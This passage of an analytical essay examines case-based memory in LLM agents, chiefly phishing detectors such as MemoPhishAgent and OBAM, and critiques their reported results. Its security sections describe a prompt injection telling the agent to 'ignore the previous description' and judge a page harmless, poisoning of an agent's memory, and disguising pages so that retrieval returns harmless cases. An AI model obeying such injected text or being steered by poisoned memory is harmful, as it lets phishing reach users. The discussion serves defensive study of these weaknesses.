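Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler memory, a store of known phishing domains and page texts that flags anything similar. It reached a recall of 0.792, so recognising known phishing seems to account for a good part of the gain, even without a record of how the agent investigated. This store was slow, at almost 50 seconds a link. The researchers describe the version with no memory as the fastest, which is more surprising because the memory is partly meant to save work on familiar pages.

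There is also reason to doubt that all the versions judged the same pages. If $A$ is accuracy, $P$ precision and $R$ recall, the share of phishing pages in a test set has to be

$$\pi=\frac{1-A}{(1-R)+R\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)}.$$

The full agent's accuracy of 0.966 implies that 22 percent of its test pages were phishing, close to the 19 percent in SocPhish. The agent without memory had an accuracy of 0.801, which implies a share of 47 percent. For every other version in the table, the implied share is between 48 and 56 percent. The researchers seem to have tested the full agent on the natural mix of pages and the other versions on samples that were about half phishing.

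Recall doesn't depend on the mix, so the 28-point gap could still be right if the phishing pages in both samples were equally hard. But accuracy does, and on the SocPhish mix the accuracy of the agent without memory would be about 89 percent instead of 80.

Separately, the paper reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.9034, but its stated precision of 0.9257 and recall of 0.9144 give 0.920. Averaging over five runs can't produce a difference that large. A second set of results, for the memory comparison, is consistent, with precision of 0.911, recall of 0.902 and F1 of 0.906, so the doubt about the first F1 score doesn't affect the main finding.

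### Pages that keep coming back

Chen and colleagues also compare the three routes in a chart without exact figures. Majority votes were nearly perfect. On pages with no match, the agent did about as well as without memory.

Partial matches had high precision but lower recall, because the agent missed some variants of known phishing pages. The researchers attribute this to caution, as the agent follows the old tool calls but still re-examines borderline evidence. Alternatively, following an old investigation may lead the agent to skip the check that would have exposed the new variant. The chart doesn't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that a phisher has a better chance of getting through by changing a page enough to turn a full match into a partial one.

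Most of the phishing pages apparently never reached the agent. Overall recall was 0.914, while the agent's recall without memory was 0.637. If votes caught every phishing page they decided, and the agent caught the rest at its memory-free rate, then votes must have decided about 76 percent of the phishing pages.

The high accuracy of those votes is hard to explain, because they are taken among the agent's own earlier verdicts. If each verdict had an independent 64 percent chance of catching a phishing page, a majority of nine would catch one only 81 percent of the time. Verdicts on similar pages are also likely to share mistakes, which makes voting even less useful. The pages that recur may be easier than average, or the version without memory may have faced a harder sample. The researchers could find out by running a full investigation on the pages that votes decided.

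The pruning test also suggests a lot of repetition. After every 50 pages, the researchers deleted the 20, 40 or 60 percent of stored cases that the agent had used least recently. Recall fell from 0.914 to 0.909, 0.902 and 0.893, respectively. If the memory started empty and gained one case per page, it never held more than about 85 cases at the 60 percent setting, yet it kept nearly all of the benefit over 2,765 pages.

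This is a very strong form of problem-distribution regularity, the tendency of new problems to resemble stored ones. SocPhish seems to contain a limited number of recurring patterns. Phishing on social media may well be this repetitive, since criminals reuse templates. But the paper doesn't report how many pages were near-copies of others, or whether the agent saw them in the order in which they appeared online. Unless it did, the test can't show how well older cases help the agent judge newer pages.

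### When stored verdicts are wrong

To see how much the agent depends on accurate cases, Chen and colleagues built a memory from 100 pages. They kept only investigations in which the agent had reported the highest confidence, and checked every verdict by hand. Then they reversed some of the verdicts and tested the agent on 500 other pages.

| Verdicts reversed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
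| None | 0.966 | 0.926 | 0.914 |
| 25% | 0.941 | 0.903 | 0.843 |
| 50% | 0.901 | 0.882 | 0.749 |

They also prepared a version with 75 percent reversed, but give no results for it. They conclude that "memory cannot directly force misclassification". The policy contradicts this, because the stored verdicts determine the answer on a full match.

Votes seem to have decided few cases in this test. When half the verdicts are reversed at random, any vote is equally likely to go either way, so about half the harmless pages decided by vote should be labelled phishing. The reported figures imply that the agent flagged only about 4 percent of all harmless pages, so votes can have decided no more than about 8 percent of them. With a larger memory and more full matches, the same errors would probably cause many more wrong verdicts.

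The baseline is doubtful too. The table's caption gives the dataset as DynaPD, but the clean-memory row matches the main SocPhish results to four decimal places in every column. The agent's accuracy on DynaPD was only 0.828. The researchers may have copied the row from the main results instead of measuring it with the 100-case memory. If so, the true size of the decline is unknown.

Random errors also do much less damage than errors chosen by an attacker. With $k$ set to 5, reversing a quarter of the verdicts at random would overturn about 10 percent of votes that had been unanimous. An attacker who got three wrong verdicts stored among the five nearest to a particular page would overturn the vote on that page every time.

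### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

In the remaining security test, the researchers added a written instruction to the screenshot of each malicious page to ignore the previous description and judge the page harmless. Recall fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. Precision fell from 0.91 to 0.83, which is odd because the researchers hadn't changed the harmless pages. Accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.86, but much of that drop may be unrelated to the attack, because the figures again imply different mixes of pages, with about 21 percent phishing before the attack and 47 percent after it.

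In the published version, Chen and colleagues add a second attack, on 500 SocPhish links, in which the inserted text identifies the page as the official site of the company that owns the hosting platform. MLLM's recall fell from 0.80 to 0.52, while MemoPhishAgent's recall and accuracy were exactly the same as under the first attack. The comparison favours MemoPhishAgent because the researchers designed this attack to exploit how MLLM checks a brand against an address. They credit the memory with part of the agent's resistance, but they didn't repeat the attack with the memory switched off.

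In both tests the attacker's text is fixed, so nobody revises a page and resubmits it after seeing whether the agent caught it. Tan and colleagues found with email agents that perfect results on older phishing are weak evidence of how an agent will perform against attacks that adapt to it. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can tune pages to get past common checks, but they don't simulate one who learns how the memory behaves.

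They also assume that no one tampers with the memory, although phishers can influence what the agent stores just by posting links. Under the three-way policy, the most dangerous pages are probably those that imitate harmless ones, because if all $k$ of the nearest cases are harmless, the agent clears the new page without following its links or searching for its domain.

A direct test would start with harmless pages that have at least $k$ close matches in memory. Researchers would add a form that steals card numbers, change as little else as possible, and run the agent on the altered pages with and without its memory. Chen and colleagues have released their code, so other groups could run this test.

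## Retrieval: finding similar cases when the attacker shapes the input

An agent can reuse only the cases that its search returns. The search starts from the new input, and in security work an attacker may have written that input. The attacker can therefore influence which cases the agent sees without changing its memory.

### From a web page to its nearest cases

To retrieve similar cases, the agent usually describes the input, often as a summary or a few keywords, and embeds the description. The program then ranks the stored cases by cosine similarity, drops those below a threshold, and returns the $k$ most similar of the rest. López de Mántaras and colleagues present the threshold and the fixed number $k$ as alternatives, but LLM agents often combine them.

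Later steps can't use anything the description leaves out. MemoPhishAgent's keywords, for instance, can be the same for a forged sign-in page and the real one. López de Mántaras and colleagues point out that how easy a feature is to observe has no bearing on whether it predicts relevance. A page's brand is easy to read, but finding out where its form sends the password takes an extra check.

In this made-up example, each embedding has only four numbers, which represent sign-in wording, urgent warnings, products and prices, and whether the page sends data to an unrelated address. The memory holds three harmless shops and three phishing pages. Each cell in the last three columns gives the cosine similarity between a stored case and a new page.

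| Stored case | Phishing page (4, 4, 1, 1) | Same page, disguised (1, 1, 5, 1) | Honest shop with customer accounts (2, 0, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless shop (1, 0, 5, 0) | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Harmless shop (0, 1, 5, 0) | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Harmless shop (1, 1, 4, 0) | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Phishing page (4, 5, 1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Phishing page (5, 4, 0, 1) | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
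| Phishing page (4, 4, 0, 1) | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

With a threshold of 0.8 and $k=3$, the agent retrieves the three phishing cases for the original page. The attacker then cuts most of the warnings and sign-in wording and adds product listings. The page still sends card numbers to an unrelated address, but the agent now retrieves the three harmless shops.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the disguised page is closer to every harmless shop than the honest shop in the last column is. Any threshold that lets the honest shop match them also lets the disguised page match.

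Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning, but the small weight of the decisive feature is realistic. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that embedding models aim to capture similarity of meaning, and that adding one constraint to a question can change the right answer while barely changing the embedding.

### What a threshold can and can't do

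Zhang and colleagues study semantic caches, which save a language model's answers and return an old answer when a new question is similar enough. This is about the simplest possible form of case-based reasoning, with no adaptation at all. Their argument about thresholds takes one line. Let $c$ be a stored question, $q^+$ a new question that its answer fits, and $q^-$ one that it doesn't fit. If

$$\cos(E(c),E(q^-))\ \ge\ \cos(E(c),E(q^+)),$$

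then every threshold that accepts $q^+$ also accepts $q^-$.

A more sophisticated comparison of the same embeddings may do better, but only up to a point. Let $X$ be the full text of both questions and the stored answer, $Z$ the two question embeddings, and $Y$ whether reusing the answer is valid. Writing $I$ for the information that one quantity carries about another, Zhang and colleagues obtain

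$$I(Y;Z)=I(Y;X)-I(Y;X\mid Z).$$

The last term is the information about validity that is in the text but not in the embeddings. No matching rule that uses only the embeddings can recover it, so the agent has to go back to the text or to the page itself.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) measured how often a cache returns a wrong answer because two requests are similar, even when nobody is attacking it. For example, how to pause a subscription and how to cancel one are very similar questions with different answers. On two public benchmarks totaling about 210,000 requests, a similarity threshold of 0.80 led to wrong answers on 11.4 and 34.3 percent of requests. At 0.99, the errors fell to 2.68 and 1.37 percent, but the cache could reuse an answer for only 36.1 and 10.9 percent of requests.

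By those last figures, about 7 and 13 percent of the reused answers were wrong even at a similarity of 0.99. The true rates are probably lower, because people who checked the benchmarks' labels found them unreliable for very similar questions. Still, a strict threshold gives up most of the benefit of memory without making the remaining matches safe.

How strict a similarity threshold is also depends on the embedding model. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports that a cosine of 0.55 is typical of a question and its nearest neighbour under one model, but below the average for two random questions under another. An operator who changes the embedding model and keeps the old threshold could match almost everything.

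Another option is to check doubtful matches before reusing them, which Xin and Abouelseoud tried for matches of intermediate similarity. With a perfect checker, a cache could reuse answers for an extra 20 to 28 percent of requests at the same error rate. An off-the-shelf checking model gained at most about 3 points on one benchmark and did worse than plain similarity on the other. Training the checker on each dataset's own doubtful matches helped on both benchmarks and on a third dataset. On customer-support messages spanning several years, however, training made results worse because the share of correct matches had drifted, which shows that a trained checker, like a stored case, can go out of date.

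Validated retrieval, an older CBR method, relies on specific tests instead of a learned score. López de Mántaras and colleagues credit it to Simoudis and Miller in 1990. Each stored case includes a set of tests and their results. After a similarity search, the system runs a retrieved case's tests on the new problem and accepts the case only if every result matches. In the example above, a test of where the form sends card numbers would rule out all three harmless shops. The attacker's input would then have to pass the tests as well as resemble a stored case.

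### How small a change can flip the answer

A small change to an input can't always alter its neighbours. Let $d_{(k)}$ be the distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest case. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves that a change $\delta$ leaves the $k$ nearest cases the same whenever

$$2\kappa\lVert\delta\rVert<d_{(k+1)}-d_{(k)},$$

where $\kappa$ limits how fast distances can change, and equals 1 for ordinary straight-line distance. A similar condition protects the verdict of the single nearest case, using the gap between the nearest case with that verdict and the nearest with the other.

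For the phishing page in the example, these two distances are 0.11 and 1.01 when all embeddings are scaled to length 1. A phishing case therefore remains nearest after any change that moves the embedding by less than 0.45, but the disguise moved it by 1.05.

The guarantee depends on a clear gap between phishing and harmless cases. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) studies what happens without this gap. It defines a classifier's robustness radius at an input as the distance to the closest input that gets a different label. Its main result is that if each label has a probability strictly between 0 and 1 around an input, then for any fixed $k$, the robustness radius at that input shrinks towards zero as the number of stored cases grows.

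The proof uses many small, separate patches around the input, each containing at least $k$ cases. Because the labels are mixed, some patch will by chance contain $k$ phishing cases and another will contain $k$ harmless ones. With more stored cases, such patches can lie closer to the input, so the attacker can reverse either verdict with a small change to the input.

A larger $k$ makes these weak spots rarer. Suppose 10 percent of the cases in a region are labeled harmless, independently of one another. The nearest case is harmless at 1 place in 10, a majority of the nearest five at about 1 in 120, and a majority of the nearest nine at about 1 in 1,100. The attacker has to search harder, but for any fixed $k$ some weak spots remain.

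Wang and colleagues also show that the problem goes away if $k$ grows at a rate of at least $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ for $n$ cases in $d$ dimensions. The vote then becomes as robust as the best possible classifier for the data. With 10,000 cases and embeddings of 768 numbers, a common size, that expression is about 8,400 before multiplying by an unknown constant, so the vote would include most of the memory instead of just the similar cases. Whether $k$ needs to be so large is an open question.

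Only some of the theorem's assumptions hold for an agent that searches text embeddings:

| Assumption | Text embeddings |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | Holds in effect. For embeddings of length 1, $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$, so distance and cosine rank cases identically |
| Both labels occur near the input | Likely wherever attackers imitate harmless pages |
| Cases are spread smoothly, and label frequencies change gradually | Partly. The cases may lie on a thin surface within the space, but reused phishing templates pile up at single points |
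| The attacker can reach any nearby point | Partly. The attacker has to find a text with the right embedding |
| Cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution | Fails when attackers adapt |
| The number of cases grows without limit | A few thousand cases are very sparse in hundreds of dimensions |

The theorem therefore warns of a risk but doesn't predict how any particular agent will perform. It may even understate the risk, because it covers only small changes. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes that a valid attack is hard to define for text, since researchers normally require the altered sentence to keep its meaning. Phishers can ignore that requirement and rewrite a whole page, as long as it still collects the victim's data.

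Wang and colleagues propose a practical defence that deletes stored examples until none has a close neighbour with the opposite label, while keeping those whose labels they can trust. It then classifies each input by its single nearest remaining example. One of their attacks moves an input directly towards the closest stored example with a different label, much as a phisher might copy a shop that has already been cleared. The defence did better than standard methods on two of three datasets.

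On the third dataset, images of handwritten digits with 784 dimensions and 2,000 training examples, it was slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones. An agent's memory has a similar number of dimensions and often a similar number of cases. Deleting conflicting neighbours would also remove the records an agent most needs to tell a real shop from its copy.

Attackers who knew the classifier and its data did better than those who could only train a substitute and attack that. An agent that keeps its memory private therefore has some protection.

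### The most similar case may be the wrong one to use

The attacks described so far exploit similarity, but the most similar case can also be the wrong one when nobody is attacking. Barry Smyth and Mark Keane made this argument in the 1990s, most fully in a 1998 article in *Artificial Intelligence*. CBR systems retrieve the most similar case on the assumption that it will be the easiest to adapt. Smyth and Keane pointed out that it may be hard to adapt, or even impossible if the system lacks the necessary knowledge. Their alternative, adaptation-guided retrieval, estimates during the search how much work it would take to adapt each case.

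Smyth and Keane, in *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, a report from 1994, tested the method in Déjà Vu, a program that designs control software for vehicles in a steel mill. The search has three stages:

1. It keeps the cases with at least one relevant feature that the program knows how to change.
2. It drops any case with a relevant difference that the program can't bridge, and estimates the work needed for the others.
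3. It looks for side effects and adds the cost of repairing them. A faster vehicle might run out of fuel, for example.

Adaptation-guided retrieval picks the stored case that needs the least work to adapt to the new problem. With 45 stored cases from one plant layout, an ordinary similarity search found the most adaptable case for 70 percent of 45 new problems. With 120 cases from eight layouts, it did so only 12 percent of the time. Adaptation-guided retrieval found the most adaptable case every time in both trials. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the method searches with the same knowledge that the program later uses to adapt the case. The method also cut the total time for 45 problems from 280 to 120 seconds.

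The drop to 12 percent happened because the similarity search matched on shared objects, so it preferred cases from the same plant even when a case from another plant was easier to adapt. A phishing detector that searches by brand can make the same mistake. For a new page that imitates Apple, it will retrieve other Apple pages, even though the most useful precedent might be a fake bank page that uses the same hosting service and the same trick for hiding where the password goes.

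People have a similar weakness. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) note in *MAC/FAC* that surface similarity matters more than shared structure when people recall something from memory, but structure matters more once they have both items in mind. If LLM agents behave the same way, an agent that compares cases well may still fail because its search never returned the right one.

Ignoring similarity altogether isn't safe either. In *An Ensemble Approach to Adaptation-Guided Retrieval*, Jalali and Leake (2014) predicted quantities such as house prices and fuel consumption from old cases chosen only by how well the available rules could adapt them. This method was less accurate than ordinary nearest neighbours on all four datasets when it used five cases per prediction, but more accurate on three of them when it used 20. A version that applied several rules to each case was the most accurate on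 all four.

A phishing verdict, unlike a price, can't be adjusted slightly to fit a new case. The closest equivalent to adaptability is the agent's ability to test the differences between the old page and the new one. If the new page has a payment form and the old one didn't, the old case is useful only if the agent can find out where the form sends its data. Detectors that rank cases by cosine similarity alone don't account for whether the agent can test such differences.

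### Learning which cases help

*Memento*, the case-based agent design from 2025, learns from experience which cases are useful. For a task $s$ and a memory $M$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ is

$$\pi(a\mid s,M)=\sum_{c\in M}\mu(c\mid s,M)\;p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a\mid s,c).$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability of retrieving case $c$, and $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the probability that the language model chooses $a$ after reading that case. The language model stays fixed, so the agent learns only by changing $\mu$. In theory, the best retrieval rule gives each case a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,M,c)/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the expected long-run value of using the case and $\alpha$ controls how much the agent varies its choices.

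The working version is simpler. A small neural network estimates $Q(s,c)$, the chance that the agent will succeed at task $s$ after reading case $c$. When a task ends, the agent receives a reward $r$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training reduces the loss

$$-r\log Q(s,c)-(1-r)\log\bigl(1-Q(s,c)\bigr).$$

A case's score for similar tasks goes up if the case helped and down if the agent failed. On the next task, the agent reads the $K$ cases with the highest scores. A simpler version retrieves cases by cosine similarity instead.

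The developers compared three versions over five rounds on DeepResearcher, a collection of questions that the agent answers by searching the web.

| Version | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 78.65 | 84.47 |
| Cases chosen by similarity | 79.84 | 84.85 |
| Cases chosen by learned value | 80.46 | 85.44 |

Learned retrieval scored highest in every round, but by the fifth it was only 0.6 points ahead of similarity search and 1.0 point ahead of the version without cases. That version improved by almost six points over the five rounds, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the case memory.

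Cases helped more in other tests. On the same collection, the answers' F1 score rose from 59.9 with no cases to 63.6 with one and 64.5 with four, then fell to 63.9 with 32. The agent also gained 4.7 to 9.6 points on three datasets that had no cases in its memory. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need many steps and tools, it scored 87.88 percent on the validation set with three attempts allowed. But it had built its memory over three passes through that set, so its 79.40 percent on the separate test set is a better guide to new tasks.

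None of these experiments included an adversary, and the design could be vulnerable to one. The network works from embeddings of the task, so the limit that Zhang and colleagues describe still applies. If a real shop and its copy have almost the same embedding, learned scores can't separate them well.

The scores also reflect past success. Suppose a case has led to 95 correct decisions out of 100, and then attackers start to exploit it. If the score were a simple average, it would fall to 50 percent only after 90 consecutive failures. A neural network could learn faster or slower than that, but only from failures that someone reports.

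Later designs differ in how much they rely on similarity. *MemQ* (2026) first limits the search to similar cases, then ranks them by both similarity and learned value, so an attacker could still influence which cases get ranked. *Jetriever* (2026) instead scores every stored memory on whether it would help answer the question. A similarity search for macarons would miss a note about almonds, for example, although macarons contain almond flour. A scorer that reads whole cases could also use details that embeddings lose, but it has to need little enough compute to run on hundreds or thousands of cases for each query.

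### Remembering what separates similar cases

Dong and Shang (2026), in *Online Boundary-Aware Memory for Case-Based Reasoning Agents*, study very similar cases that have different right answers. With an ordinary case memory, the agent retrieves contradictory precedents and has to work out how they differ. Their system, OBAM, developed at Amazon, stores the difference between such cases in memory.

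The agent retrieves up to five individual cases and two "boundary entries", each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. A boundary entry records what a group of similar cases have in common, the possible outcomes, and a rule for telling them apart. In one medical example, a patient with cystic fibrosis had symptoms that suggested a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The agent correctly changed its diagnosis to bronchiectasis after retrieving a boundary entry in which cystic fibrosis was the deciding factor.

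After each decision the agent receives the right answer. OBAM then measures how far the retrieved cases $R$ agree with one another, as the share of pairs with the same label:

$$\mathrm{agree}(R)=\frac{\text{number of pairs in }R\text{ with the same label}}{\binom{|R|}{2}}.$$

Five cases make ten pairs. If all five have the same label, agreement is 1. A 4–1 split gives 0.6 and a 3–2 split gives 0.4. With the threshold at 0.5, only a 3–2 split counts as disagreement when there are two labels and five neighbours. OBAM uses the result to decide what to store:

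| Type | Condition | What OBAM does |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Agreement is below 0.5 | Writes a new boundary entry or improves an existing one |
| Interior | Agreement is at least 0.5, and the new case fits the majority | Stores the case with a probability of 30% |
| Outlier | Agreement is at least 0.5, and the new case contradicts the majority | Discards the case |
| Novel | Fewer than five similar cases and no boundary entry | Always stores the case |

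Dong and Shang tested the system on 1,600 emails, labelled genuine or phishing, and on legal, medical and product-review tasks. These are the accuracies on the emails:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory or examples | 0.805 | 0.738 |
| Fixed examples | 0.847 | 0.822 |
| Plain case retrieval | 0.894 | 0.875 |
| OBAM | 0.926 | 0.917 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, plain case retrieval made about 170 errors and OBAM made about 118. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and OBAM was also the most accurate on every other task. Retrieving only one neighbour lowered OBAM's accuracy on the emails to 0.876, which makes sense because a single case leaves no pairs to check for disagreement.

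These results don't show how OBAM would perform against an attacker who adapts. Dong and Shang shuffled the emails, which removed any change over time. A phishing campaign that arrived in one burst would be spread across the whole test, and the agent could have seen some of its emails before most of them came up. The agent also learned the right answer after every email, which is rare outside a benchmark.

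Some of the rules the agent learned look easy to exploit. One boundary entry describes crude emails with obvious signs of fraud as genuine and emails with plausible stories as deceptive. The reason given for the first half is that legitimate services send reports about spam, and the rule helped the agent recognise a real one. But an attacker who discovered the rule could write a crude email to make the agent more likely to judge it genuine. Dong and Shang warn that noisy or biased feedback could entrench a false distinction in memory.

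OBAM's treatment of outliers is a more serious problem. Suppose the memory holds many harmless shop pages and an attacker copies one of them to steal card numbers. The agent retrieves five harmless neighbours for the copy, so agreement is 1. When the agent learns that the copy was phishing, OBAM classifies it as an outlier and discards it. The same happens to each later copy, so the agent could receive a hundred confirmed examples of the attack and keep none of them. Even if one of the five neighbours were a phishing case, agreement would be 0.6 and OBAM would still discard the new case.

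OBAM would treat an attack that resembles nothing in memory as novel and store it, so the agent can learn from unfamiliar attacks. But the same rule can stop the agent from learning from attacks that imitate harmless cases, and past verdicts do the most harm with those attacks.

Dong and Shang discard outliers because they expect them to be noise. But labelling errors should be scattered, while copies of an attack cluster together. If 2 percent of labels are wrong at random, 100 legitimate shop pages will produce about two outliers, so ten outliers among 100 similar pages would be hard to explain as noise. OBAM could keep outliers in a separate list and add a group of similar ones to memory once it is larger than labelling errors would explain.

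## Reuse: copying a verdict, following an old trajectory or checking each step again

After retrieving old cases, the agent has to choose whether to reuse the verdict, the steps that led to it, or the reasons for those steps. This choice largely determines whether old reasoning still works when an attacker changes the attack. CBR researchers worked out the differences between these options in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly for planning programs.

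### Editing a solution or replaying its reasons

Copying reuses the old answer unchanged, while transformational reuse edits it to fit the new problem. *Case-Based Plan Adaptation*, Muñoz-Avila and Cox's review of planning from past cases, gives the example of CHEF, a program that planned recipes. CHEF used a rule that raspberries can replace strawberries to turn a strawberry soufflé into a raspberry one. It worked only from the recipe, not from the reasoning that had produced it.

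Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, had proposed this kind of editing in *Learning by Analogy* and built a program that did it for algebra and route planning. He soon ran into its limits. Carbonell (1985), in *Derivational Analogy*, describes a programmer who has written quicksort, a sorting method, in Pascal and now needs it in Lisp. Translating the old program line by line produces bad Lisp. It is more useful to go back through the decisions behind the program, keeping the strategy of dividing the list and sorting the parts but choosing the data structures again.

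Derivational replay stores each decision with its reasons, the alternatives, and the earlier decisions and facts on which it depends. For paths that failed, it stores why they looked promising and why they failed. Carbonell also wanted a record of "volatile assumptions", such as another agent's cooperation. Nearly every fact on a web page that an attacker may have written is volatile in this sense.

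To reuse the case, the program goes through the old decisions in order:

1. If the reasons for a decision still hold, it keeps the decision.
2. If they don't, it looks for a different justification for the same decision.
3. If there is none, it picks another alternative, tries to make the missing condition true again, or gives up on the case.

Changing a decision doesn't invalidate later decisions that didn't depend on it. The program can return to a path that failed if the cause of the failure is gone. Carbonell notes that the program can restore a missing condition only if it controls that condition, not if an uncooperative outsider does.

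Veloso and Carbonell (1993) built the first full version in *Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY*. In one of their examples, a planner has to move objects with a rocket that can't fly back. Flying after loading only one object strands the rest, and the planner records that failure and its cause. With two objects, the planner found a plan in 4.5 seconds. With four, it took 117.5 seconds from scratch, but only 7.75 seconds when it replayed the two-object case. In two more complicated domains, replay cut search by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6.

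### One changed payment button

Suppose an agent cleared a small shop's page last month, after the investigation in the table. Since then, criminals have taken over the shop's account and changed where the payment button leads. Everything else on the page is the same. (The example is made up.)

| Step | Finding last month | Why it mattered | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the page | Products and a payment button | A shop has a good reason to ask for payment | Same |
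| Search for the shop | Five years of reviews | The business is real | Same |
| Follow the button | Leads to a payment company's own site | The shop never sees the card number | Leads to an unrelated address |
| Search for the payment company | Well known and trusted | The card number is safe there | Same |

An agent that copies the verdict clears the page again, because nothing in the procedure looks at the button.

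Transformation depends on which edits the program can make. A program with rules only for new products and new prices has nothing to edit here, so it also clears the page. An agent that repeats the old trajectory's tool calls might do better, since it could follow the button and notice the new address. But it could just as easily skip that step to save time, search for the payment company whose logo is still on the page, and find the same excellent reputation as before.

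Replay stops at the third step because the button no longer leads to the payment company. The search for the company depended on that finding, so its result no longer supports the verdict either, although the shop's reviews still provide whatever support they did before. The agent can't make the button lead to the payment company again, because the attacker controls it. But according to the record, the agent considered card theft last month and rejected it because the payment company received the card number. That reason no longer holds, so card theft is possible again, and the agent's next step is to examine the new address.

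MemoPhishAgent doesn't record reasons separately, so it can follow an old investigation but can't replay one in Carbonell's sense. This may partly explain why it missed some variants of known phishing pages when the match was only partial.

Replay also helps a phishing detector less than it helps a planner. PRODIGY saved time because checking a condition takes a moment, while searching for a plan takes minutes. In the shop example, checking the third step means following the button, which is the investigation itself. With replay, the agent doesn't have to work out what to check, but it still has to do most of the checking. An operator who expects memory to save a lot of time will be tempted to skip the checks that make replay safe.

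### Five verdicts, or one verdict five times

Many systems copy the majority verdict of several old cases instead of a single one. This helps a great deal if the verdicts are independent. If each of five is wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least three are wrong is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx 0.0086,$$

or about 0.9 percent. But suppose the agent investigated only the first page and copied its verdict to the other four. Then all five are right together or wrong together, and the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, as often as a single verdict. If this happens in a quarter of votes and the verdicts are independent in the rest, the error rate is about 3.1 percent.

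A five-to-nothing vote can come from five independent verdicts or from five copies of one verdict, and the vote count doesn't distinguish them. Suppose each "harmless" verdict is nine times as likely for a harmless page as for a phishing page. Five independent verdicts then multiply to a factor of $9^5$, or 59,049, in favour of harmless, while five copies of one verdict give a factor of only nine. To tell them apart, the system has to record which verdicts came from a real investigation and which were copied from an earlier case.

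Even independent verdicts wouldn't be enough against an imitation, because the calculation assumes that all five voters answer the same question, and old verdicts concern old pages. Five investigators could have independently and correctly cleared five honest shops without any of them seeing the changed button.

### When repairing a plan is as hard as making one

Nebel and Koehler (1995) showed in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that repairing an old plan is not guaranteed to be easier than making a new one. In their model, a problem has an initial state, a goal and a set of operators. Each operator requires certain facts to be true or false and changes others. A plan is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to the goal. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for PSPACE-complete problems stays fast on every large instance.

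Nebel and Koehler first consider "conservative" modification, which has to keep as much of the old plan as possible. The formal question is whether some plan solves the new problem and contains at least $k$ steps of the old one. They prove that for some restricted kinds of problem, planning from scratch takes only polynomial time but conservative modification is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. This holds even if the old and new problems start from the same state and their goals differ by a single fact. Conservative modification is harder because the program has to find a plan that preserves much of the old one, instead of any plan that works.

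Dropping that demand removes the extra difficulty but doesn't guarantee that reuse is faster than planning from scratch. If planning in some domain is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard, then so is adapting a plan to a goal that differs by one fact. This is plausible because a planner could start with no goals, which the empty plan satisfies, and add the real goals one at a time, repairing the plan after each. If every repair were easy, planning from scratch would be easy too. Finding the best match between the objects in an old problem and those in a new one is also NP-hard, so a system can lose time before it begins the repair.

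Nebel and Koehler expect reuse to be faster in some situations, and point out that existing systems don't insist on keeping as much of the old plan as possible. Citing their work as evidence against reuse, as people often do, therefore goes too far. Muñoz-Avila and Cox add that derivational replay is no harder than planning from scratch with the same planner, even in the worst case, since the planner uses the old case only as a guide to which option to take at each choice. In the experiments they know of, replay was significantly faster on average.

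The results are at best indirect evidence for LLM agents. They concern running time in a world with complete and reliable rules, whereas an LLM agent rarely searches until it has a provably correct answer. It can adapt an old investigation very quickly and get it wrong. Two points still seem to apply to LLM agents. Changing one fact can require a completely different solution, so a small edit may not be enough even when the similarity score is high. And an instruction to stay close to the old investigation gives the agent a second aim, which can conflict with reaching the right verdict.

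de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, asked when repair does become manageable. They keep the old plan whole and allow "glue" steps before and after it. Requiring the number of glue steps to be small isn't enough. Requiring the program to build them from a small set of possible actions is, because the running time then explodes only with the size of that set and not with the size of the whole problem. When the program reuses just the sequence of actions and ignores the states that the old plan passed through, none of the limits they studied helps. It would be a stretch to apply this directly to web pages, but it does favour storing what an agent observed at each step along with which tools it called.

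### The case for letting a language model adapt

Older systems adapted poorly mainly because they had too little knowledge. CHEF needed a rule for every substitution, and PRODIGY needed a formal description of every action in its domain. Nobody has such a description of the web. Leake observed that experts often resist spelling out their rules, and Carbonell found naval experts on ship fires "incredibly poor" at it.

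An LLM has read about soufflés, ships and phishing, and needs no rule to see why a payment button shouldn't lead to an unrelated address. Hatalis and colleagues build this into their definition of adaptation. For a new problem $q$ and retrieved cases $\mathcal{C}_q$, the adapted solution is

$$\hat{s}=f_{\mathrm{LLM}}(q,\mathcal{C}_q,\Theta),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters. They divide the work into selecting the relevant parts of old solutions, changing them to suit the new problem, and combining the results.

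Bergmann, Brand and colleagues make a similar case in *EXAR*. They describe adaptation as traditionally one of the most knowledge-intensive parts of CBR, and report that LLMs can now rewrite an old solution from an instruction or a few examples. But in their proposed architecture, separate agents verify the results, and each item in memory has a confidence score and a record of where it came from. That record could also reveal the five copied verdicts in the voting example.

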